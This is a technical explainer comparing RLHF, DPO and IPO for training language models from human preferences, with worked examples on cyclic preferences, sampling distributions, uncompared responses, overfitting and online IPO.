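Shi and colleagues call the game with logit payoff a natural generalisation of RLHF to preferences without a reward. On such preferences, standard RLHF solves neither this game nor ΨPO with the logit. RLHF fits a reward that reproduces win rates, whereas ΨPO averages the log-odds. In the cyclic example with uniform μ, A's lead over C is 0.417 in fitted reward but 0.597 in average log-odds. At τ = 0.4, RLHF therefore gives A a probability of 0.677, and ΨPO gives it 0.784. The two objectives agree exactly only when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

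### Choosing a payoff

The case for using probabilities as the payoff is weaker than their wide use might suggest. Ye and colleagues write that they chose the probability "mostly for historical reasons" and that their analysis would extend to log-odds with slight changes. Zhang and Ranganath doubt that the identity, Ψ(q) = q, should be the only payoff researchers consider. Probabilities and log-odds both pass the voting-theory tests that Shi and colleagues apply. However, some increasing functions do not keep the game constant-sum. The logarithm, Ψ(q) = log q, fails because it penalises a likely loss far more than it rewards the corresponding win.

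Zhang and Ranganath compared payoffs by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with PPO on two sets of comparisons, one from Anthropic and one from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. A separate judge model relabelled the comparisons and scored the results. At τ = 0.1, with payoffs from the judge itself, the identity payoff had win rates over the original model of 68% and 66% on the two datasets, against 50% and 54% for the logit. With payoffs from a fitted reward model, the two were almost level at about 70% on Anthropic's data, and the logit led by 67% to 54% on OpenAssistant's. No payoff was best across all settings. How far each run reduced its own loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of payoff did, so these differences probably reflect optimisation more than the objectives. The opponent was always the original model, so these runs do not test whether a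 learning opponent helps.

The table below sorts the objectives by payoff and opponent. The numbers are the optimal or equilibrium probabilities of (A, B, C) in the cyclic example, with μ uniform where the opponent is fixed. The temperature is 0.1 for the identity and 0.4 for the logit because the logit is steeper around even preferences.

| Payoff | Fixed opponent μ | Learning opponent |
|---|---|---|
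| Identity: p | IPO (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | Nash learning from human feedback (0.387, 0.129, 0.484) |
| Logit: log(p/(1 − p)) | ΨPO with logit payoff; same as RLHF under Bradley–Terry (0.784, 0.040, 0.176) | Game with logit payoff; same as RLHF under Bradley–Terry (0.376, 0.087, 0.537) |

In this example the opponent matters more than the payoff. Under both payoffs, the most likely response is A when the opponent is fixed and C when the opponent learns. The table places IPO by the objective it is meant to maximise. Zhang and Ranganath put its training loss in a separate class with DPO's, because lowering either loss does not necessarily raise the win rate.

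## When does DPO find the same policy as RLHF?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF policy solves the game with logit payoff, so DPO solves that game too whenever it finds the same policy as RLHF. The two methods are certain to agree under four conditions:

- They use the same comparisons, reference policy and temperature.
- The data are unlimited, so each pair's share of wins equals its true preference probability, which must lie strictly between 0 and 1.
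- The sampling distribution μ gives every response some probability.
- The policy class, meaning the set of policies that the model can represent, contains the optimal policy.

Under these conditions, DPO and RLHF find the same policy even if raters' preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, the preferences may form a cycle, although the policy then need not solve the game.

### Both methods fit the same reward

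Azar and colleagues prove this more general version of the equivalence. Take any reward r, and let π_r(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) be the policy that RLHF would find for it. The derivation of DPO gives τ h_π_r(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) for every pair, so the two losses are equal term by term:

L_DPO(π_r) = L(r).

For any reward r, however badly it describes the raters, the DPO loss of its RLHF policy π_r equals the fitting loss of r. Conversely, any policy π that gives every response positive probability is the RLHF policy for the reward τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If r̂ minimises the reward-fitting loss, then no policy can have a lower DPO loss than π_r̂, because the reward for such a policy would have a lower fitting loss than r̂. The second stage of RLHF therefore produces a policy, π_r̂, that also minimises the DPO loss.

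If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the fitted reward r̂ equals the true reward up to a constant. If it doesn't, no reward can reproduce the preferences exactly, so r̂ only approximates them, and RLHF and DPO both use the same approximation.

The two losses are equal for a dataset of any size. Unlimited data matter because they make r̂ reflect the raters' true preferences instead of sampling error, and because they ensure that the loss has a minimum. Azar and colleagues have to assume that a minimum exists, because a response that always wins would push its fitted reward to infinity.

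The theorem applies to an idealised form of RLHF, in which the reward model can give any response any score and the second stage reaches the exact maximum of J. In practice, reward models are networks that can't represent every assignment of scores, and PPO only approximates the maximum.

### The shared policy depends on which responses raters compared

In the cyclic example with uniform sampling, the fitted rewards for (A, B, C) are (0.417, −0.417, 0), and both DPO and RLHF find the policy (0.478, 0.207, 0.315) at τ = 1. These figures depend on the sampling distribution μ, because the fitted rewards reproduce each response's win rate against μ. If μ produces mostly C, the rewards mostly reflect how A and B do against C. B then gets the highest reward, because it beats C and A loses to C.

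The table gives the shared policy at τ = 1 for four sampling distributions. The preferences and the uniform reference policy are the same in every row, and the data are unlimited.

| Sampling distribution μ (A, B, C) | Policy found by DPO and RLHF (A, B, C) | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.478, 0.207, 0.315) | A |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.422, 0.079, 0.499) | C |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.743, 0.139, 0.118) | A |
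| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.281, 0.388, 0.330) | B |

Any of the three responses can get the highest fitted reward, depending on the sampling distribution μ. When one response makes up nearly all of the data, the response that beats it gets the highest reward. If μ is the von Neumann winner, (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), every response wins exactly half its comparisons, so the fitted rewards are all zero and both RLHF and DPO return the reference policy at any temperature.

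None of this happens when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The true reward then minimises the loss on each pair separately, so the weights on the pairs don't matter as long as μ covers every response. The two methods therefore need the same comparisons to find the same policy only when preferences depart from the model. In the cyclic example, an RLHF reward model fitted to data rich in A would lead to a policy that favours C, while DPO on data rich in B would favour A.

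Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how much loss is unavoidable when preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. They draw three responses independently from μ, add up the log-odds round the loop, square the sum and average over draws. The result, which they call the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds, provided that the squared log-odds have a finite average. This condition rules out preference probabilities of 0 or 1.

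The paper's main theorem compares DPO's population loss with that of an ideal predictor that can give each pair its own probability. With a flexible enough model, the best achievable DPO loss exceeds the ideal predictor's loss by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If the true and predicted probabilities all stay between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, so a larger network cannot remove it.

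In the cyclic example, the log-odds round the loop sum to 3.008. Three uniform draws are all different with probability 2/9, and otherwise the sum is zero, so the triangle-curl is 2.01. By the theorem, the excess loss is at most 0.084 per comparison. The fitted reward has an excess loss of 0.064. Predicting 50% for every pair would give an excess loss of 0.091, so fitting a reward removes only about 30% of the avoidable loss.

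Wills and colleagues also connect the loss to a simpler measure, the share of ratings for which training raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. Across the three pairs of the cyclic example, the shared policy does this for 57% of ratings, fewer than the 63% reached by the best rankings of the three responses. Following the majority on every pair would give 70%.

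The analysis also includes an estimation error that shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows, but the triangle-curl term remains however large the dataset is. The analysis does not compare DPO with RLHF, but because the two losses are equal, a reward model that can express the same rewards has the same limit.

### Responses that raters never compared

Suppose we add a third response, y₃, to the two-response example. The reference policy is uniform over all three, but raters only ever compare y₁ with y₂. At τ = 1, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂), so it is minimised by each of the infinitely many policies with π(y₁) = 4π(y₂). One gives (y₁, y₂, y₃) the probabilities (0.571, 0.143, 0.286). Another gives them (0.008, 0.002, 0.990), so it almost always produces y₃, which nobody has rated.

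The DPO loss is the same for both policies, even though the KL divergence from the reference is 0.14 for the first and 1.04 for the second, close to the maximum of log 3 = 1.10. The loss contains the KL penalty only through the probability ratios between compared responses, so it can't stop probability from moving to y₃. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for the IPO loss, with μ split evenly between two of three responses.

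RLHF has the same gap in its data, so the comparisons do not determine r(y₃). Each value that the reward model might assign to y₃ leads to one of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. The two methods are therefore still formally equivalent in the sense that they have the same set of solutions, but they may not choose the same one.

In RLHF, the probability of y₃ depends on how the reward model generalises to it. If the reward model scores y₃ between y₂ and y₁, the RLHF policy gives y₃ a probability between 1/6 and 4/9. The second stage also samples y₃ and penalises the policy for producing it too often.

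The DPO loss does not determine the probability of y₃, so the result depends on the optimiser. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, with π proportional to the exponential of the score, each gradient step raises the score of y₁ and lowers that of y₂ by the same amount, leaving the score of y₃ unchanged. Starting from the reference, training ends at (0.571, 0.143, 0.286), the same policy that RLHF would find if r(y₃) were halfway between the other two rewards. A language model has no separate score for each response, so training on y₁ and y₂ also changes y₃, in a direction that the loss does not control. Calandriello and colleagues warn that offline training can in this way produce bad policies that choose responses outside the data while the measured loss stays low.

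Coverage also has to link the responses together. If raters compare y₁ with y₂ and y₃ with y₄, but never compare responses across the two pairs, the loss does not determine how to divide probability between the pairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, therefore require a chain of comparisons between any two responses before they extend results about pairs to whole policies. Independent draws from a μ that covers every response satisfy this requirement with unlimited data. Real datasets fall far short of it. When a prompt has only one rated pair, no comparison links that pair to any other response.

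### Policies that cannot express the reward

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it cannot represent every policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study this case in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data are unlimited. Each policy the model can represent implies a reward, τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). They prove that DPO selects the policy whose implied reward gives preference probabilities closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence on each pair of responses and weighted by how often that pair is compared.

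If the optimal policy is in the class, the divergence can be zero on every pair and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, DPO has to trade errors on one pair against errors on another, with the comparison counts determining how those errors are weighted. RLHF instead maximises J over the policies in the class, so the two methods may find different policies.

Gopalan and colleagues construct a case in which DPO does harm. The best, middle and worst of three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy has a single parameter θ, and gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising the probability of the best response therefore lowers that of the middle one, and vice versa.

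Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. Raters prefer the middle one 73% of the time. To match that figure, DPO has to raise θ, which lowers the probability of the best response. The proof covers high temperatures, where the policy stays near the reference and the implied rewards are approximately linear in θ. In this example the gaps between implied rewards are exactly linear, so the same thing happens at τ = 1:

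| Policy at τ = 1 | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| Optimal without the restriction on policies | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.58 |
| RLHF within the class | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 1.42 |
| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons for each pair | 0.481 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost only middle against worst | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.85 |

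RLHF with the true reward cannot produce a policy with a lower average reward than the reference policy. The reference policy has zero KL penalty, so its J equals its average reward. The optimum has at least as high a J, and its KL penalty cannot be negative, so its average reward must be at least as high too.

DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of the middle response against the worst outnumber each of the other two pairs by about 3.65 to 1, assuming those two pairs are equally common. If both responses are drawn independently from μ, and the middle and worst are equally likely, this happens when the best response makes up less than 12% of the samples. This is plausible, since developers often train a model because it rarely produces its best responses.

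More data from the same μ would not help, because the failure occurs at the minimum of the population loss. The example has only one parameter, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how large it is in a model with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fitted reward can lie outside the set implied by the policy class. They report that language models trained with AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than those trained with DPO.

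### Does the reference policy have to agree with the raters?

Yang and colleagues claim that the equivalence needs a further condition. In every comparison, they argue, the RLHF policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the closed form for RLHF, this means

log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/τ.

The condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response so strongly that the reward gap cannot make up for it. According to the paper's theorem, DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives.

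In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs at τ = 0.1. The reward gap divided by τ averaged 0.20, while the reference model's log-ratio had a standard deviation of 46.69. A failure rate near one half is unsurprising when the log-ratio varies so much more than the scaled reward gap. The log-probability of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so differences in length and wording can easily outweigh a reward gap of that size.

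A two-response case is enough to check the theorem. Let raters prefer y₁ with probability 0.8, as before, but let the reference policy give y₁ a probability of only 0.1. At τ = 1 the condition requires log(0.1/0.9) = −2.197 to be greater than −1.386, so it fails. RLHF multiplies the odds of y₁ by 4, from 1/9 to 4/9, and so gives it a probability of 0.308. The population DPO loss counts the 20% of comparisons that y₁ loses as well as the 80% that it wins:

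−0.8 log σ(h) − 0.2 log σ(−h), where h = h_π(y₁, y₂).

The DPO loss has its minimum at h = log 4, which also multiplies the odds of y₁ by 4. DPO therefore gives y₁ the same probability as RLHF, 0.308, so the population optima can agree without the extra condition.

Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their proof counts only the recorded winner of the pair. Without the comparisons that y₁ loses, raising π(y₁) always lowers the loss, so the RLHF policy cannot be the minimum. But that argument applies equally when the reference policy is uniform and the condition holds. In their appendix, they accept that the algebra behind DPO is valid whichever response the RLHF policy favours, and attribute the disagreement to DPO's tendency to increase the gap without limit. That tendency comes from one-sided data, whatever the reference policy.

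Yang and colleagues are right in their broader warning that DPO can lower its loss while the policy still favours the rejected response. In the two-response case, the probability of the preferred response, y₁, rises from 0.1 to 0.308, so it remains the less likely response. They call the policies between the reference and an even split an undesirable solution space, but here the RLHF optimum lies inside it. They acknowledge that RLHF can also favour the rejected response, as a trade-off for staying near the reference. An objection to that trade-off is an objection to the KL penalty, and so applies to both methods.

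Their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a margin to the DPO loss that pushes the policy further towards the preferred response. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 32.6% after CPO and 28.9% after DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended answers, its length-corrected win rate was 26.6% after CPO and 25.1% after DPO.

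The difference was larger when they deliberately spoiled the reference policy by first training it on rejected responses. With rejected responses from 20%, 30% and 40% of the dataset, the condition failed for 53%, 57% and 60% of pairs. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, this time with GPT-4.1 as the judge, were:

| Share of the data used to spoil the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
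| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These runs suggest that a margin helps when DPO starts from a poor reference policy. They do not include an RLHF model, so they cannot show that DPO and RLHF find different policies.

Finite preference datasets are usually one-sided. This means the compared responses can be divided into two groups such that raters made at least one comparison across the groups and always preferred the response from the same group. Widening the reward gap between the groups then always lowers the reward-fitting loss, so the loss has no minimum. A prompt with a single recorded comparison always meets this condition, so if the policy can treat each prompt separately, the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

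## What does the identity preference objective change about overfitting?

If one response wins every recorded comparison, the DPO loss has no minimum. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix this problem. It replaces the logit payoff with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the loss has a finite target for every comparison. Other bounded losses also prevent the problem, and IPO has not consistently outperformed DPO on language models.

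### When every comparison agrees

Suppose y₁ wins every comparison with y₂. The DPO loss then keeps falling as h = h_π(y₁, y₂) grows and π(y₂) approaches zero, however large τ is. The objective uses the logit of the preference probability, which is infinite at 1, while the KL penalty for always answering y₁ is only τ log 2 with a uniform reference.

Unanimous results are common in small samples. In the two-response example, y₁ wins all three comparisons in a dataset of three with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. More than half of these datasets therefore push DPO towards always answering y₁, although with unlimited data and τ = 1 it would give y₁ a probability of 0.8. With ten comparisons, y₁ still wins all ten 11% of the time.

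No training run actually reaches an infinite log-ratio. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, treats training as over once the gradient with respect to h falls below a small tolerance ε. For a pair with a constant winner, this happens at

h = (1/τ) log(τ/ε − 1), provided that τ > 2ε.

With ε = 0.001, h stops at about 46 for τ = 0.1, 6.9 for τ = 1 and 0.9 for τ = 10, so a higher temperature keeps the policy closer to the reference in a finite run. At very low temperatures the relation reverses, because τ also scales the gradient, and a very small gradient barely moves the policy. When Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a fixed learning rate, the KL divergence per token peaked at 0.83 for τ = 0.002 and was 0.54 for τ = 0.01. The failure that Azar and colleagues describe occurs at the minimum of the loss, so stopping early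 partly avoids it.

### Does a separate reward model protect RLHF?

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this problem because its reward model underfits. Fitting unanimous comparisons exactly would also require an infinite reward gap in RLHF, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gap finite. If the gap stops at 3, RLHF gives y₁ a probability of 0.95 at τ = 1 and 0.57 at τ = 10, so the temperature works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

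The limit on the reward provides this protection, and two stages alone would not. The DPO loss of a policy equals the fitting loss of its implied reward, so limiting τh to 3 in DPO would produce the same policy. Underfitting can explain why an RLHF policy stays near the reference, but it doesn't make the fitted preferences accurate. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) object that RLHF and DPO both treat the fitted reward as exact, however few comparisons support it. Their version of RLHF restricts rewards to a fixed range, but three unanimous comparisons would still push the fitted gap to the edge of that range.

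### From win rates to a squared loss

IPO starts from the ΨPO objective with the identity payoff, where the win rate p(y ≻ μ) takes the place of the reward. The optimal policy is therefore

π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ).

Taking logarithms and subtracting the expression for y′ removes the normalising constant, as in DPO:

h_π⋆(y, y′) = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/τ.

Azar and colleagues turn these equations into a single loss by squaring the error in each and averaging over pairs:

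E[(h_π(y, y′) − (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/τ)²], with y and y′ drawn independently from μ.

Developers do not know the win rates, and estimating them would amount to training a reward model. A dataset has only labels. Let I(y, y′) be 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues show that the win-rate difference can be replaced by this one label:

E[(h_π(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/τ)²].

The two losses agree up to a constant after averaging over pairs, even though the label's average for an individual pair, p(y ≻ y′), generally differs from the target it replaces, p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ). Let a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h_π(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′). When we expand the squares, the only policy-dependent terms that could differ are the products of h_π with the target.

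With the label, averaging over y′ turns the a(y) part into E[a(y) p(y ≻ μ)]. In the a(y′) part, y′ wins when the label is 0, so averaging over y gives E[a(y′)(1 − p(y′ ≻ μ))]. Because y and y′ have the same distribution, the difference is

E[a(y)(2p(y ≻ μ) − 1)].

With the win rates, the product expands to 2E[a(y) p(y ≻ μ)] − 2E[a(y)] E[p(y ≻ μ)]. E[p(y ≻ μ)] is the average win rate of μ against itself, which is 1/2, so this is the same expression.

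The argument requires the two responses to be independent draws from the same distribution. Datasets that pair a large model's response with a small model's, as the Olmo 3 data do, don't meet this condition. With such data, minimising the label-based loss may not produce the policy that maximises the identity objective.

The last step uses each recorded comparison in both orders, with label 1 for the winner first and label 0 for the loser first:

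½[(h_π(y_w, y_l) − 1/τ)² + h_π(y_w, y_l)²] = (h_π(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

L_IPO(π) = (1/N) Σ (h_π(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))².

Every comparison has the same target, 1/(2τ), and moving beyond it raises the loss again.

### A single minimum

Azar and colleagues prove that if μ and π_ref give positive probability to exactly the same responses, the population loss has a single minimum, at π⋆, among policies that also cover exactly those responses. If such a policy has one adjustable score per response, the loss is a quadratic function of the scores. This quadratic is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every score, which doesn't change the policy, so there are no other local minima where training could get stuck. A neural network shares parameters across responses, so the theorem does not guarantee the same for a language model.

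In the theorem's setting, the IPO loss reaches its minimum at a finite h even when preferences are certain. Suppose y₁ always beats y₂ and μ draws each with probability 1/2. Their win rates against μ are 3/4 and 1/4, so the minimum is at h = 0.5/τ. With a uniform reference, the optimal policy gives y₁ probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and approaches 0.5 as τ rises.

More generally, if y₁ wins a share q of its comparisons with y₂, IPO stops at h = (2q − 1)/(2τ) and DPO at h = log(q/(1 − q))/τ. In the two-response example with unlimited data, IPO at τ = 0.216 matches DPO at τ = 1. The last column of the table uses this lower temperature to separate how each method responds to sampling error from the overall strength of training.

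| Wins for y₁ in three comparisons | Chance | DPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited data | | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

At matched strength, the two methods nearly agree when the sample is split and differ when it is unanimous. IPO still moves too far after three wins out of three, but only from 0.80 to 0.91.

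The bound depends on τ and can be loose. At τ = 0.1, a common setting, one comparison raises the target odds of the preferred response by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If a prompt has only that comparison and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 0.993, whether or not most raters would prefer it.

### Experiments with a few responses

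Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on small problems without prompts. The first had three responses and one comparison per pair, in which y_a beat y_b, y_b beat y_c, and y_a beat y_c. They trained three adjustable scores for 18,000 steps, starting from a uniform policy, and repeated each run ten times. DPO moved to always answering y_a at every temperature τ they tried. IPO stayed near the reference when τ was high. Its exact optimum gives y_a a probability of 0.96 at τ = 0.1 and 0.45 at τ = 1.

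Such a consistent ranking is weak evidence of real preferences. Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a ranking in six of the eight equally likely outcomes and a cycle in the other two.

The second experiment concerned a response, y_c, that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO again ignored the reference at every temperature, while IPO lowered the probability of y_c gradually. The dataset as printed does not produce this result, because it contains only one win for y_a over y_b and one for y_b over y_a, with no comparisons involving y_c. Both losses are therefore lowest when y_a and y_b keep their reference ratio, whatever the probability of y_c. The claim does hold if raters compare y_c with other responses and always reject it. If y_a and y_b each beat the other once and each beat y_c once, DPO drives the probability of y_c to zero at any temperature, while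 IPO gives it a probability of 0.23 at τ = 1.

The third experiment used four responses with a partly cyclic set of preferences:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y₁** | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **y₂** | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **y₃** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **y₄** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄, which beats every other response, and DPO favoured y₁. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference for y₁ over y₂. But with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, DPO would also favour y₄, whose win rate against μ is 0.69, compared with 0.50 for y₁. DPO's fitted reward reproduces each response's win rate against μ, and a higher fitted reward always means a higher fitted win rate. DPO and IPO therefore rank responses in the same order, relative to the reference, whenever they share a μ that covers every response. The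 reported disagreement must come from how the comparisons were sampled or how the policies were optimised. The lasting difference is in how concentrated the policy becomes, with the exact optimum giving y₄ a probability of 0.78 under IPO and more than 0.999 under DPO.

A larger test used 1,000 random comparisons among 1,000 responses that raters liked equally. On average, about 23% of responses in such a dataset lose every comparison they appear in, and another 23% win every comparison. DPO pushed some losing responses to probabilities as low as e⁻⁵⁷ and stayed far from uniform even at high temperatures. IPO also did not reach the uniform policy at low temperatures, but it came close at higher ones. With 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as the data grew, and IPO needed fewer comparisons. These two tests favour IPO by construction,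 because the reference was already the best policy and any method that moved less from it would score better.

### Separating the loss from the KL penalty

IPO changes both the payoff and the shape of the loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lets us study the shape alone by writing the loss for each comparison as f(τh), where f is convex and slopes downwards at zero. DPO uses f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), and IPO, up to a constant factor, uses f(z) = (2z − 1)². SLiC, another preference method, is based on the hinge loss f(z) = max(0, 1 − z), which is flat once z reaches 1.

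For any such f, the policy that minimises the loss is the one RLHF would find with a reward fitted by the same f. Changing f changes the fitted reward but not the KL penalty. IPO uses the squared loss, so it is equivalent to RLHF with a reward model trained by squared error. The fitted reward is then the win rate p(y ≻ μ) plus a constant.

When one response always wins, the result depends on the slope of the loss f at large gaps. DPO's logistic loss always has a negative slope, so each update widens the gap, though by less and less. The hinge loss is flat past its threshold, so it stops widening the gap there, and the squared loss shrinks the gap once it passes the target. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-response ranking experiment with six losses. The logistic loss and two others with an always-negative slope led to a deterministic policy, while the squared, truncated squared and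 hinge losses kept the policy closer to the reference. The hinge loss doesn't come from the identity payoff, so avoiding this failure doesn't require a bounded payoff.

Conservative DPO, a variant that Kruzhilov lists, also limits overfitting by assuming that a fixed share of labels are wrong. If that share is 10%, the loss for an always-winning response has its minimum at h = log(9)/τ, or about 2.197/τ. The variant keeps the logistic loss and the Bradley–Terry model, but the temperature again controls the result.

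Close to the reference policy, the losses differ mainly in strength. Tang and colleagues expand the loss function f around zero and show that, up to the h² term, any smooth f gives a loss of the same form as IPO. For DPO the target is 2/τ instead of 1/(2τ), so DPO starts out like IPO at a quarter of the temperature. Comparing the two methods at the same τ therefore changes the strength of training as well as the loss.

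Their early language-model experiments support this. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled a set of summary comparisons and judged the results. The losses gave similar trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence, and reached similar best win rates at similar divergences. In this report's notation, the squared loss did best at a temperature of about 0.5 and most of the others at about 10.

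### IPO and DPO on language models

Recent comparisons also find little difference. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each method separately on instruction-following and summarisation tasks, with at least six temperatures and four learning rates. After tuning, IPO and the other alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse. Performance depended more on whether a loss uses the gap between two responses, as DPO and IPO both do, or scores each response separately.

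Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared the methods on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, using Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes:

| Parameters | DPO accuracy | IPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 52.2% |
| 7 billion | 83.9% | 81.4% |

IPO was more accurate than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but less accurate at 7 billion. Li also trained DPO and 19 variants, including IPO, five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. No variant did significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of tests. All these runs used τ = 0.1, so IPO pulled the policy more strongly towards the reference than DPO did. The accuracies don't directly measure how far each policy had moved.

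Practical advice favours IPO more than these results do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for noisy labels and for training with several passes over the data, and warns that DPO degrades after the first pass, but gives no measurements for this advice. Li's runs made three passes, and DPO still finished within about three points of IPO at every size, plausibly because short runs and a well-chosen temperature stop DPO long before it gets near a deterministic policy.

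### What a bounded loss leaves unsolved

IPO's optimum depends on the sampling distribution μ. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed μ makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences. In the four-response table, y₄ beats every other response. But if μ gives y₂ a probability of 0.7 and each other response 0.1, the win rate is 0.79 for y₁ and 0.73 for y₄, so IPO ranks y₁ above y₄. DPO would make the same mistake, since it ranks responses by the same win rates.

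A sampling distribution μ chosen to suit the preferences can make IPO rank the Condorcet winner first, but developers would have to know something about those preferences beforehand. Chen and colleagues also find a large class of preferences for which IPO orders responses correctly under any μ. In this class, responses can be ranked so that whenever A is above B and B is above C, A is preferred to C at least as strongly as A is to B and as B is to C. The class includes Bradley–Terry preferences.

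Even then, μ affects how far IPO separates the responses. Suppose three responses have rewards log 9, log 2 and 0, the reference is uniform and τ = 0.1. If nearly all samples from μ are the worst response, IPO makes the best response about 10 times as likely as the middle one. If nearly all are the middle response, the factor is about 24. DPO's optimum doesn't change with μ here, because the Bradley–Terry model holds, so the dependence on μ is a disadvantage of IPO on data of this kind.

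IPO also weakens the effect of strong preferences that the data support well. A response that wins 990 of 1,000 comparisons moves only 1.6 times as far as one that wins 800, compared with 3.3 times under DPO, because raising a win rate from 80% to 99% adds only 19 percentage points to IPO's objective. Lowering τ increases the movement, but it does so for poorly supported preferences too. For a single pair, neither loss distinguishes three wins out of three from 1,000 out of 1,000.

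The fixed target can also leave pairs ranked incorrectly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this for any pair where the reference policy's log-ratio favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ), which is 5 at τ = 0.1. The reference log-ratios that Yang and colleagues measured varied far more than that. If they were roughly normal and centred on zero, a policy with zero IPO loss would still rank the rejected response higher in about 46% of pairs. As with DPO, this is partly the intended effect of staying near the reference.

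IPO also shares DPO's weakness on responses that no rater compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far either probability moves from its reference value.

Tang and colleagues explain how this differs from a KL penalty. Near the reference, an offline loss penalises the average of h² over pairs drawn from μ. The gradient of this penalty has the same form as the gradient of the KL divergence, except that the KL gradient uses pairs drawn from the current policy. In their summarisation runs, the two penalties rose together at high temperatures, but the link weakened at low temperatures as the policy moved away from the reference. Drawing the comparisons from the current policy would make the two gradients match, and Calandriello and colleagues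 build their online version of IPO on such comparisons.

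## Why does IPO solve the preference game when its data come from the current policy?

Offline IPO finds the best reply to a fixed sampling distribution μ. If both responses in each comparison come from the current policy instead, the policy becomes its own opponent, and training can stop only at a policy that is the best reply to itself. If the policy is flexible enough, this stopping point is the equilibrium of the regularised preference game.

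### Replacing the fixed data

Calandriello and colleagues call this version online IPO. At each update, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability p that a rater would prefer the first. The training code computes the IPO loss twice, once with the first response as the preferred one and once with the second. It weights these losses by p and 1 − p respectively, and adjusts the policy to lower their sum.

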